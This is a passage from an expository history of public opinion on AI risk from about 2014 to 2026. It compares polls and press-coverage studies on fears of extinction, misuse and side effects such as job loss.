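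The warnings that followed were shorter and mostly about the later stage. At MIT that October, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, compared developing AI to summoning a demon. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, reported that Musk had warned "in no uncertain terms" of humanity's biggest existential threat. *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, published by CSER, a Cambridge research centre on such risks, gives a fuller and more tentative quotation. Musk said that if he had to guess at the biggest threat, it was "probably that", and that he was inclined to favour some regulation.

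Hawking made his best-known remark when asked about the software he used to communicate. He said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", as the BBC reported in *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* in December 2014. He reasoned that such a machine would take off on its own and redesign itself ever faster (Ingham and Mollard, 2014, *Artificial intelligence*). Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, also expressed concern on Reddit, saying he did not understand why some people weren't concerned (Markoff, 2015, *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away*).

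Other events kept the subject in the news. In *The AI Wars*, Conn (2015) lists the growing popularity of *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, and two open letters. Conn was writing for the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the conference, so the list may favour the institute's own work. The open letter of July 2015 was about autonomous weapons. Tegmark, whose group released it, told Scientific American of the danger, and the magazine called such weapons a terrorist's dream. Hawking and Musk, the people best known for fearing a machine takeover, signed the letter, so they also feared human misuse of machines.

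Researchers had their own reason for paying more attention. Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the Asilomar panel with Horvitz, remembered its members feeling no urgency and regarding warnings from outside the field as alarmist. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, he wrote that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had finally started to work.

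### What AI researchers replied

Many others thought the warnings were overblown. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI researcher and philosopher in Paris, told Ingham and Mollard that Hawking had no evidence that a technology would develop separately from humans. Tony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, thought full AI was many decades away. Bostrom agreed that the threat wasn't immediate and said the applications of the time, including military drones and automated surveillance of the internet, were still under human control. But he expected machines to eventually surpass human intelligence and thought the transition would bring existential risks.

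Andrew Ng, chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. But he expected robots to take people's jobs, according to Fortune (2016). He didn't mind other people setting up committees on killer robots, as long as he didn't have to join one.

Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), in *Rise of Concerns About AI*, gave a fuller reply. Thomas Dietterich was then president of AAAI. The two wrote that computer scientists must keep investigating loss of control even if they judged the risk very small and distant, but that five nearer problems mattered more:

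- bugs in AI software;
- cyberattacks on AI systems;
- machines that follow an instruction too literally, such as a self-driving car that races to the airport at 125 mph because its passenger asked to get there as fast as possible;
- confusion when control passes between a person and a machine;
- the effects of automation on jobs and on the distribution of wealth.

Of the risks Dietterich and Horvitz listed, only cyberattacks involve someone who means harm, and even there the AI system is the target rather than the weapon. The other risks are malfunctions or side effects. Dietterich and Horvitz also regarded many stories about runaway superintelligence as versions of the car that takes its instruction too literally. They considered the two kinds of danger continuous and thought engineers could start on both by teaching machines to work out what people intend and to ask when unsure.

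In October 2016, the social scientist Kate Crawford and the legal scholar Ryan Calo argued in *Nature* that fears about AI's future impact were distracting researchers from the real risks of systems already in use (Crawford and Calo 2016). They also wrote that there was no agreed way to measure those systems' lasting effects on people, in a passage that appears in Boing Boing's *AI's blind spot* (2016). Their argument is an early version of the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of future catastrophe from AI reduces concern about its present harms. But they were writing about researchers, who have limited time and grant money. The argument is weaker for members of the public, who can worry about both.

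On HackerNoon, Fast and Horvitz also gave priority to nearer problems. They found it troubling that public concern about radical progress was growing while experts were becoming more sceptical that it would come soon, and they thought worries about jobs and military uses should shape policy more directly. Their account of the experts is hard to reconcile with Selman's, in which many researchers were growing more concerned. Each account may be true of a different group, since Selman was describing only a good fraction of the field.

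### What the polls found

In March 2015 Fortune's *Forget the naysayers, robots pose no threat to humanity, these experts say* (2015) suggested that fear of robots, computers and automation might be at its highest since the B movies of the 1950s. At the end of that month, Monmouth's interviewers began telephoning 1,005 American adults. They asked how worried people were that machines with artificial intelligence could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Sixteen per cent were very worried and 28% somewhat worried, which makes 44%. The other answers were "not too worried" (28%) and "not at all worried" (27%), which makes 55%. (When Monmouth asked again in 2023, the majority had reversed.)

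The people who had heard most about AI were not the most worried, although they should have been if the warnings of Hawking and Musk had frightened people. The share who were worried was 44% among people who had heard a lot about recent developments, 42% among those who had heard a little and 47% among those who had heard nothing. Worry differed much more by education, with 54% of people with no more than a high-school education worried, compared with 28% of college graduates. Graduates were also more likely to have heard a lot about AI, so their lower level of worry may have hidden some effect of the news. Only 12% of the sample, about 120 people, had heard a lot, which is too few to settle whether the news had an effect.

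Monmouth also repeated the question from 1987. The share expecting more harm than good was 42%, much the same as before. The share expecting more good than harm fell from 20% to 11%, and the share expecting equal amounts rose from 29% to 43%. Part of that rise may have come from people with no opinion, since 12% of respondents are unaccounted for in the 1987 results and only 4% said "don't know" in 2015.

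In both years, pessimists outnumbered optimists among the public on Monmouth's question, while optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones in *The New York Times*. Fast and Horvitz thought that polls supported their finding of more optimism than pessimism, and one of the polls they cited does fit. In CBS News' *60 Minutes/Vanity Fair poll* (2016), 53% of Americans called the quest to advance AI important and only 15% called it dangerous. But a person can think AI is important and still expect it to do more harm than good.

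More of Monmouth's respondents worried about side effects than about extinction, as far as answers to different questions can be compared. Seventy-two per cent thought that machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy. Most disliked handing decisions to machines, whether or not the machine was a weapon, but they opposed autonomous weapons less than the campaign against killer robots might suggest. Fifty-four per cent thought it a bad idea to use armed drones that tell enemies from civilians and decide which buildings to attack, compared with 67% for self-driving delivery trucks and 65% for robotic nurses.

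Two years later Morning Consult, a US polling company, put 39 questions about AI to 2,200 American adults. Its report, *What Americans Are Most Worried About When It Comes to Robots* (2017), concluded that people feared concrete uses, such as robot surgery, more than the abstract threat of AI outpacing humans, but the results are less clear than that. About seven in ten were uncomfortable with AI performing surgery or flying a plane. But *Poll Shows Strong Support for AI Regulation* (Scherer, 2017) lists answers to another set of questions, in which the abstract threat put more people off than a concrete one. In those answers, 57% said the statement "Machines may become smart enough to control humans" made them less likely to support AI research, compared with 51% for "robots can cause mass unemployment".

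Some respondents may not have been reading carefully, since 31% said that the prospect of mass unemployment made them *more* likely to support the research. Scherer, who writes about AI and the law, put two question marks beside that figure.

In the same poll, 50% agreed that AI is humanity's greatest existential threat and 31% disagreed. This claim is much more extreme than Monmouth's, yet a larger share accepted it than had said they were worried in 2015. Opinion may have changed in two years, but the agree-or-disagree format probably raised the figure. Two British polls from 2016 differ even more. In a YouGov survey for the British Science Association, 36% thought that the rise of AI threatened humanity's long-term survival, according to Business Insider's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* (2016). When YouGov asked Britons that year to pick up to three likely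 causes of human extinction, 5% picked robots or AI, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023).

| Source of the figure | What people had to do | Share who saw AI as a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University, US, 2015 | Say how worried they were about a threat to human existence | 44% |
| CBS News, US, February 2016 | Choose whether human or artificial intelligence was the greater threat to humanity | 30% |
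| Business Insider, reported March 2016 | Say whether AI threatened long-term survival | 36% |
| YouGov, Britain, 2016 | Pick up to three likely causes of extinction | 5% |
| Scherer, US, 2017 | Agree or disagree that AI is the greatest existential threat | 50% |

The share ranges from 5% to 50% in about two years, and most of that variation must come from differences in the questions. Someone who thinks AI might end humanity can still rank nuclear war, disease and climate change ahead of it. They would probably count towards Monmouth's 44% and the British Science Association's 36%, but not towards YouGov's 5%, and would have no reason to agree that AI is the greatest existential threat.

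The CBS poll, a telephone survey of 1,021 adults, came closest to comparing fear of humans with fear of machines. Two out of three respondents called human intelligence the greater threat, and 30% chose artificial intelligence. That is close to the 33% who picked autonomous AI agents in the Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, but the alternative in that poll was people using AI to do harm. "Human intelligence" in the CBS poll covers everything people might do to one another, including nuclear war, with or without AI. The CBS poll was also more lighthearted, with a question about where respondents would shelter from a robot army, to which 14% answered that they would welcome their new overlords.

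## Surveys that set misuse and machine failure side by side, 2018 to 2022

The polls of 2015 to 2017 used different wording for their questions about extinction, jobs and weapons, so their results don't show which danger people thought was more likely or more important. In June 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, of the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford, asked the American public the same questions about each of 13 AI problems. Some were kinds of misuse, such as surveillance, and others were failures of the machine itself. Their paper *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that earlier research had mostly covered one issue at a time, such as facial recognition or autonomous weapons.

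### Thirteen AI problems on the same scales

The full results are in Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). YouGov interviewed 2,387 adults online and kept 2,000 whose gender, age, race and education matched those of the adult population. Each of them saw a random five of the 13 problems, one at a time and in random order, so between 738 and 807 people judged each problem. After reading a short description, they answered three questions about the next ten years:

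- how likely the problem was to affect large numbers of people in the United States;
- how likely it was to affect large numbers of people around the world;
- how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage it carefully.

For likelihood, people chose one of seven ranges, from less than 5% to more than 95%, and Zhang and Dafoe averaged the midpoints. For importance, "not at all important" scored 0 and "very important" scored 3.

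| Problem | Nearest kind of fear | Likelihood in the US | Importance (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Misuse | 69% | 2.56 |
| Fake and harmful content online | Misuse | 69% | 2.53 |
| Data privacy | Misuse, mostly | 67% | 2.62 |
| Cyberattacks | Misuse | 66% | 2.59 |
| Job loss to automation | Side effect | 62% | 2.50 |
| Unsafe autonomous vehicles | Side effect (malfunction) | 62% | 2.56 |
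| Value alignment | Autonomous machines | 60% | 2.55 |
| Errors in diagnosing disease | Side effect (malfunction) | 60% | 2.52 |
| US-China arms race | Misuse or autonomous machines | 60% | 2.52 |
| Bias in hiring | Side effect | 60% | 2.54 |
| Bias in criminal justice | Side effect | 56% | 2.53 |
| Critical AI system failure | Side effect (malfunction) | 55% | 2.47 |
| Autonomous weapons | Misuse or autonomous machines | 55% | 2.58 |

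Respondents rated the four misuse problems clearly more likely than any of the others. Value alignment, or making an AI's goals match human ones, was in the middle at 60%. Critical AI system failure (breakdowns in military systems, power grids or hospitals) was near the bottom.

The order by importance was different. Data privacy and cyberattacks came first and second, but autonomous weapons, rated the least likely problem on the list, came third. Value alignment came sixth, a hundredth of a point behind surveillance and slightly ahead of fake content. Only critical system failure ranked low on both likelihood and importance.

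All 13 average importance ratings lie within 0.15 of a point of one another, and a rough calculation from the published answers gives each a margin of error of about 0.06. Data privacy does outrank critical system failure, but the scores are too close to show whether Americans cared more about surveillance or value alignment. Rating questions tend to produce bunched scores like these. Ratings varied more by age than by problem. About 85% of Americans older than 73 called each problem very important, compared with 40% of those younger than 38.

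People gave autonomous weapons a 62% chance of affecting many people around the world, nearly eight points higher than for the United States and by far the widest such gap on the list. They may have pictured foreign battlefields. The description mentioned both robots that attack without human control and terrorists who could deploy the weapons. It also began with a ban, and some people may have been rating the ban rather than the weapons.

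Value alignment also rose, to 64%, when people considered the whole world. Zhang and Dafoe multiplied likelihood by importance to get a combined score. Value alignment ranks fifth on the worldwide version, directly behind the four misuse problems, and seventh on the American version.

### Judgement or unfamiliar wording

Zhang and Dafoe used the specialist term "value alignment" only as a label in their charts, so respondents did not need to know it to rate the issue. They read that companies and governments should make sure AI systems are "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values", and that AI might unintentionally make decisions that go against its users' values, such as physically harming people. About 15% answered "I don't know" when asked how important the issue was, compared with 14% for surveillance and 14% for fake content, which suggests that the description did not confuse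 respondents.

In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), AI and machine-learning researchers rated the importance of the same 13 problems. Their ratings overlapped considerably with the public's, and both groups put data privacy, surveillance and the safety of autonomous vehicles among the top five. The two groups differed particularly widely on competition between the US and China. Because the researchers understood the terms, the overlap counts against the idea that the public's ranking came from confusion, though general agreement across 13 problems doesn't prove agreement about alignment.

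The wording may have raised the rating for value alignment. Hardly anybody would rate being "safe" and "trustworthy" as unimportant, and someone could give the item a 3 while thinking of a faulty appliance.

The importance score for critical system failure is harder to explain. The survey described such failures as events that could kill at least 10% of all humans, yet respondents rated them less important than value alignment, which was illustrated with harm to individuals. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that people gave system failure a lower score because they thought it improbable, and that the importance question therefore understates concern about unlikely catastrophes. That is probably part of the explanation, but respondents thought autonomous weapons were at least as unlikely to affect many Americans and still ranked them third in importance. Worldwide, they did consider the weapons somewhat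 more likely than the failures. The label may also matter, since "system failure" suggests a power cut more than mass deaths.

The 55% figure for critical failures is also strange if taken literally, because few people can have believed that an accident killing hundreds of millions was more likely than not within ten years. The middle answer on the scale was "40-60%", and Zhang and Dafoe suspected that people had arranged their answers to another part of the survey around the midpoint. The percentages are better evidence of how people ranked the problems than of how likely they thought each one was.

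Some respondents were also not paying much attention. In another question, 486 people were asked which of ten products used robotics, and only 68% ticked industrial robots. Zhang and Dafoe traced failures like this to people who finished the survey unusually quickly or slowly. Careless answers would have pushed the scores for the 13 problems closer together.

Familiarity with the problems probably mattered more than familiarity with the words. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, had testified to Congress that April about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data. In May the consultancy announced that it was closing, and interviewing began in June. Zhang and Dafoe note that the media were widely covering privacy, cyberattacks, surveillance and online manipulation at the time. These problems were already happening, so people had good reason to think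 them likely, but the same survey in a year of robot accidents might have produced a different order.

### The next ten years and the long run

None of the 13 problems was a machine takeover, and a ten-year limit suits questions about misuse better than questions about a machine that doesn't exist yet. Zhang and Dafoe also asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost every economically relevant task better than the typical human. Of the respondents, 34% expected its long-run effect on humanity to be bad, including 12% who chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction", and 27% expected it to be good.

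Before the questions about AI, each person rated five of 15 global risks, chosen at random, over the next ten years. They gave harmful consequences of AI a 45% chance of happening, tied with synthetic biology for the lowest, while cyberattacks got 68%. AI also ranked second lowest for the damage it would do, just above the failure to address climate change.

Zhang and Dafoe suggested that either the average American didn't see AI as much of a global risk, or people worried about advanced AI but expected the harm to be more than ten years away. The 12% who chose possible extinction are evidence for the second explanation. But the median respondent put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028 at 54%. People who expected the machine that soon but not the harm must have thought the harm would take a while to follow, or they hadn't connected the two questions.

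The survey also included an experiment on warnings. Everyone read that the US and China were beginning an AI arms race, and some people read a further passage. Two groups of about 500 read that the countries might deploy military AI they could not fully understand or control. One group's passage ended with Elon Musk's remark that competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. The other group's passage ended with Stephen Hawking's remark that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, along with his hope that researchers could use it for good.

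When asked whether the US should invest more in military AI, 14% of those who had read no further passage disagreed, compared with 20% of those who read Musk's warning about a war between countries and 13% of those who read Hawking's warning about civilisation. Only Musk's warning had a detectable effect, and it was small. This is weak evidence that people respond more to human dangers, because Hawking's hopeful ending may explain the difference.

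### A European comparison

Zhang and Dafoe also repeated a question from a 2017 Eurobarometer, a survey the European Union runs in its member countries. It asked whether people agreed that robots and artificial intelligence require careful management. Across the 28 countries then in the EU, 88% agreed, ranging from 75% in Romania to 96% in the Netherlands. In the United States, 82% agreed. The lower American figure reflects more people with no opinion (12% against 5%) rather than more disagreement (6% against 7%).

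In the American version, a third of the respondents saw the statement with "AI" alone and a third with "robots" alone. Agreement was 84% for AI and 82% for robots, a difference that could be due to chance, so the word "robots" did not alarm people more in this question. But anyone with any worry about AI can agree that it needs careful management. The near-unanimous agreement in Europe and America could reflect fear of hackers, employers or rebellious machines, and the question does not distinguish among them.

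### Eight stories about AI in Britain

In Britain, where 91% agreed with the Eurobarometer statement, *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) tested how people felt about the stories that films and commentators tell about AI. It surveyed 1,078 members of an online panel that the market research company GfK ran for the BBC, and weighted the answers to represent the UK population. The 85% who had heard of AI then saw eight short statements in random order. Cave and Dihal had drawn the statements from a theory that each of four common hopes for AI has a matching fear. For example, the hope that machines will free people from work is paired with the fear that people will become obsolete.

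People rated each story from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). Scores of 1 to 3 counted as concern and 8 to 10 as excitement.

| What AI might do | Had heard the story | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make people over-reliant and replace humans in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Make people prefer its company to that of humans | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
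| Let computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Make people more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |
| Provide smarter weapons and strengthen the military | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Let people live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |

In the two most worrying stories, people lose something as a side effect of machines doing what people want, and nobody has to intend any harm. Cave and colleagues meant one story to be about work and the other about personal relationships, but they admit that they mixed the definitions by mistake, so the 51% for over-reliance can't be used to measure fear for jobs.

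The story of computers becoming more powerful than us, which Cave and colleagues call "Uprising", came only six points behind. Of the respondents, 30% thought it likely, 16% thought it unlikely, and about a fifth expected it to affect them in their lifetime. The statement was milder than the label, however, because a person can worry about powerful computers without imagining a revolt, for example because a few companies would own them.

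None of the eight stories describes misuse. The closest is about smarter weapons, which the theory treats as a hope because the weapons would protect their owners. Twice as many people were concerned about this story as were excited by it. Cave and colleagues suggest that people may not identify with "their" military, may feel they have no control over it, or may object to machines that choose whom to kill. The first two reasons are about the people in charge, and the third is about the machine.

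Respondents again expressed fear of the people in charge when they could write freely. Nearly 62% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and when Cave and colleagues asked why, many blamed business or government. One respondent expected companies to go ahead whatever individuals thought, and another considered governments too weak to restrain the "maniacs" creating AI. A ninth story, about a government or company using AI against the public, might well have ranked near the top.

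Putting concern and excitement at opposite ends of one scale also hides people who feel both strongly, because they would have to give a middling score. Lee found in 1963 that admiration for computers and unease about them were independent.

### Did the press mostly print killer robots?

Cave and colleagues found that people with lower incomes and less education were less likely to have heard the Uprising story (39%, against 47% of the rest). They had expected the reverse, because tabloids emphasise the story and often print pictures of the robot from *The Terminator* beside innocuous news about AI. Their source for the claim about tabloids was the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), whose findings came from discussions. Their own respondents' answers give little support to the idea that the film shaped people's view of AI. Of the 622 who described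 AI as they would to a friend, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned any fiction, and two of those named *The Terminator*.

Researchers who counted articles about artificial intelligence found that the press wrote mainly about business. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) sampled 399 articles that mentioned artificial intelligence in five US newspapers between January 2009 and September 2018, in proportion to how much each newspaper had published on the subject each year. Three graduate students recorded each article's main topic, the benefits and risks it mentioned, and how specifically it discussed them.

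| Main topic | Articles (of 399) |
|---|---|
| Business and economy | 143 |
| Science and technology | 96 |
| Politics and policy | 49 |
| Threats | 34 |
| Ethics | 25 |
| Science fiction | 15 |
| Education | 15 |
| Entertainment | 13 |
| Other | 9 |

Threats were the main topic of about one article in twelve. There were only about a third as many articles on threats and science fiction combined as on business. Slightly more articles mentioned at least one benefit (211) than at least one risk (190). The most common risks mentioned were the technology's shortcomings, job losses and threats to privacy.

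British coverage focused even more on business. The Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018) analysed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the institute's summary, and people from industry were the largest group of sources. The coverage often repeated companies' self-interested claims about AI's value.

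Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) tested the killer-robots claim directly in *Contending Frames*, the largest count. They searched 7.9 million articles that US sources had published between 2012 and 2020, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They then looked for words and phrases typical of four ways of presenting AI: as a competition between countries or companies, an economic gold rush, the end of human work, or a source of killer robots (autonomous weapons). They counted an article as a killer-robots article if it mentioned AI together with terms such as "slaughterbots", "laws of war" or "threat to humanity".

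Only 480 articles did so, about four in every thousand that mentioned AI. The competition theme appeared in 1,702, and more than 95% of the articles used none of the four themes. If anything, the search terms were broad, since they included "human control" and "existential risk", which can appear in articles that have nothing to do with weapons.

The figure of four in a thousand understates how often many readers came across killer robots, because the collection included press-release services and investment websites. PR Newswire, which distributes company announcements, supplied more articles with one of the four themes than any newspaper did, and only 27 of its 671 were about killer robots. In *The New York Times*, killer robots were the most common of the four themes, with 121 articles, against 105 for competition, 79 for the end of work and seven for the gold rush. They were also the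 most common in *Slate*. Someone who read about AI in publications like these could reasonably have thought that journalists were obsessed with killer robots.

Even in *The New York Times*, articles on killer robots probably made up less than a tenth of AI coverage. Chuan and colleagues found 1,475 articles there mentioning artificial intelligence up to September 2018, compared with 121 on killer robots up to 2020. This fits with Fast and Horvitz's finding that the newspaper published more optimistic than pessimistic articles about AI.

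The killer robots theme peaked as a share of AI articles in 2015, when it was almost as common as the competition theme. Imbrie and colleagues connect the peak with publicity work by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants such weapons banned, and a smaller rise in 2017 with the short film *Slaughterbots*. By 2020 killer robots appeared in 0.2% of AI articles and were the rarest of the four themes.

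Neither American count settles the point about tabloids. The only tabloid in Chuan and colleagues' set, the *New York Post*, published 14 of the articles they found. Imbrie and colleagues searched text, so they would have missed a picture of the Terminator above a routine article about a factory.

Killer robots also differ from a machine takeover, and Imbrie and colleagues did not count takeover or surveillance as a separate theme. Chuan and colleagues did record takeover and misuse separately, and the main difference they report is how specifically journalists discussed each one, which they rated on a three-point scale when an article mentioned a risk. Misuse was among the five risks that journalists discussed most specifically, along with ethical problems, job losses, privacy and the technology's shortcomings. Journalists were vaguer about threats to human existence and about AI running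 out of control. They could describe incidents of misuse, such as a stolen database or a faked video, but could only quote predictions about a takeover.

Ethics came up in 8% of the sampled articles from 2017 and 27% of those from 2018, when mentions of threats also reached a new high. Most of the articles that raised ethical questions did so briefly, with a general mention of privacy or misuse in the headline, introduction or last paragraph. The Cambridge Analytica scandal probably accounts for some of the increase. If so, the people who answered Zhang and Dafoe's questions in June 2018 had been reading about misuse more often than in any earlier year, though seldom in depth.

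## Extinction warnings and the claim that they distract from present harms, from 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Over the next six months, several well-known people warned that AI might end humanity. On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI research, and Elon Musk signed it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in early May to talk about the dangers of AI. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

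Critics replied that talk of extinction drew concern away from harm AI was already doing. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo had made a similar complaint about AI researchers in 2016. In 2023 critics extended the complaint to newspapers, governments and the public.

### Worry about extinction before the warnings

Americans had become more worried before any of these warnings appeared. Monmouth University telephoned 805 adults in the last week of January 2023 and repeated its 2015 question about whether machines with AI could threaten the existence of the human race. The share who were worried had risen from 44% to 55%, and the share who were very worried from 16% to 25%. The 11-point rise is about twice the poll's margin of error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

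Worry about extinction had grown without any general turn against AI. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good was 42% in 2015 and 41% in 2023, and the share who thought that thinking machines would hurt jobs and the economy went from 72% to 73%.

ChatGPT may explain the rise, since 60% of respondents had heard of it, but people who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI were about as worried about extinction as people who had heard little or nothing. Adults under 35 were more likely than average to have heard a lot, yet they were less worried than people aged 55 and over (46% against 61%). There was no poll between 2015 and 2023, so the rise could have come at any time in those eight years.

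People who had heard more news did seem warier of what people do with AI. Of those who had heard a lot, 45% thought it a good idea to use facial recognition to identify people entering public places such as stadiums, compared with 71% of those who had heard nothing. Patrick Murray, who directed the poll, guessed that the better informed knew about incidents such as theatres using the technology to keep out lawyers who were suing them. If he was right, following the news made people more alert to misuse without making them more afraid of extinction.

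### Polls during and after the warnings

In early April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. In a follow-up poll, at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more people than AI did.

If the later warnings had frightened many more people, the share should have risen by the end of 2023. It was 43% when YouGov (2023) repeated the question on 20 November, after the CAIS statement and an international summit on AI safety in Britain. It was 37% in March 2025 and 43% again that June (YouGov, 2025). The American polls started after the release of ChatGPT and the pause letter, so they could have missed an earlier jump. In Britain, YouGov had been asking people since 2016 to pick the most likely causes of human extinction, and the share choosing AI rose by ten points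 in 2023.

Concern can also change within political groups while the overall level stays steady. In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%.

The most widely quoted number of 2023 was higher than any of these. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, say 61% of Americans* (2023) described an Ipsos online poll of 4,415 adults, conducted from 9 to 15 May. In the poll, 61% agreed that AI poses risks to humanity, 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure. Among 2020 voters, 70% of Donald Trump's supporters agreed, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's. Reuters also described the 61% as believing that AI could threaten civilisation. That is a stronger claim, because someone thinking of fraud or fake news could agree that AI poses risks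 to humanity without expecting civilisation to fall.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked about the fear of extinction from AI in several ways in April. It recruited 2,444 adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and adjusted the answers statistically to represent the US population. It estimated that 9% of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% within 50 years. When people had to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction, 42% picked nuclear war and 4% picked AI. AI came last among the five named threats, behind climate change, an asteroid and a pandemic (8%).

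| When (2023) | Source | What Americans had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Monmouth University | Say how worried they were that AI could threaten human existence | 55% very or somewhat worried |
| April | YouGov | Say how concerned they were that AI would end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| April | Rethink Priorities | Judge how likely AI was to cause extinction within 50 years | 22% said at least moderately likely |
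| April | Rethink Priorities | Pick the likeliest cause of extinction | 4% picked AI |
| May | Reuters | Say whether AI poses risks to humanity | 61% agreed |
| June | Rethink Priorities | Say whether they agreed with the CAIS statement | 59% agreed |

As in the polls of 2015 to 2017, the smallest share comes from the question that compared AI with other dangers. Rethink Priorities also asked how much people worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives, and estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all. Daily worry correlated more strongly with expecting AI to do more harm than good than it did with expecting extinction. This may be because people can picture losing a job more easily than human extinction.

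Rethink Priorities estimated that 48% of Americans expected AI in general to do more good than harm, compared with 9% in Monmouth's poll less than three months earlier. Rethink Priorities offered more gradations of good and harm. It also suspected that Monmouth's description of AI as computers able to think for themselves had made people imagine a hostile machine. People paid to answer online surveys may also like technology more than people who answer telephone polls.

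In a survey on 2 and 3 June, a few days after the CAIS statement, Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 26%, but the median was about 15% and the most common answer was about 1%. Many people seem to have agreed with the statement without worrying much day to day. Daily worry had barely changed since April, and 68% still worried at most a little. A person picked at random in June had a 52% chance of being more worried than one picked in April, where 50% would mean no change.

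Some of those who disagreed did so because they feared people more than machines. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* categorizes the reasons given by the 31% of a new sample who disagreed with the statement. The most common reason was other priorities (36%), particularly climate change, followed by denials that AI would cause extinction (23%) and the view that AI was not yet a threat (22%). About 9% said that people would always control AI. One respondent thought the greater danger was from "governments around the world using the tech on their own people". A pollster would correctly count that person as unconcerned about extinction from AI, but the person was plainly worried about AI.

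### What the press covered after ChatGPT

The claim that extinction took over the conversation can be checked against news coverage. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles about AI published by national news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to find the articles that described a harm, summarise each harm and categorise it. This gave them 16,312 articles, each of which could fall into several categories.

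About half of the articles (50.6%) described what the researchers called societal risks, mainly economic harms (25.3% of all articles) and the use of AI to deceive and manipulate people (18.5%), especially in politics. A third (32.9%) covered legal risks and risks to people's rights, such as loss of privacy and discrimination. Existential risks, including loss of control over AI, appeared in 7.2%.

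The exact shares are somewhat uncertain. Two of the researchers had sorted 1,060 of the summaries by hand, and when GPT-4o sorted the same ones, it put about 15% in a plainly wrong category. The researchers could download only about a quarter of the articles they were looking for, because many had disappeared or were behind paywalls. Neither problem seems large enough for a category measured at one article in 14 to have actually dominated the coverage.

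*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a companion study of six countries, sorted the harms into the categories of the AI Risk Repository, a database that Slattery and colleagues built. One category, malicious actors and misuse, covers disinformation, cyberattacks and targeted manipulation. Another combines economic and environmental harms, most of which are side effects.

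| Country | Articles about harm that mentioned misuse | Articles about harm that mentioned economic or environmental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 38.6% | 34.5% |
| United Kingdom | 38.0% | 36.8% |
| Israel | 34.9% | 25.1% |
| India | 34.5% | 28.9% |
| South Africa | 32.5% | 44.6% |
| United States | 31.1% | 37.3% |

Misuse was the most common kind of harm covered in four of the six countries, but not in the United States, where most of the polling is done. The category that includes autonomous machines, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", made up 21.4% of articles in Israel, 20.0% in the United States, and less elsewhere. These figures overstate the share of stories about runaway machines, because the category also includes chatbots that don't work well. Left-leaning American outlets tended to write about weaknesses such as safety rules that users could easily get around,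 while right-leaning outlets wrote more about extinction and loss of control.

The misuse category has a similar problem, because each political side feared misuse by the other. Right-leaning American outlets mentioned misuse in 43.1% of their articles about harm, more than any other group, but this included the government using AI to make the technology "woke" or to suppress conservative views. Left-leaning outlets came next, at 36.2%, with stories about AI spreading far-right propaganda.

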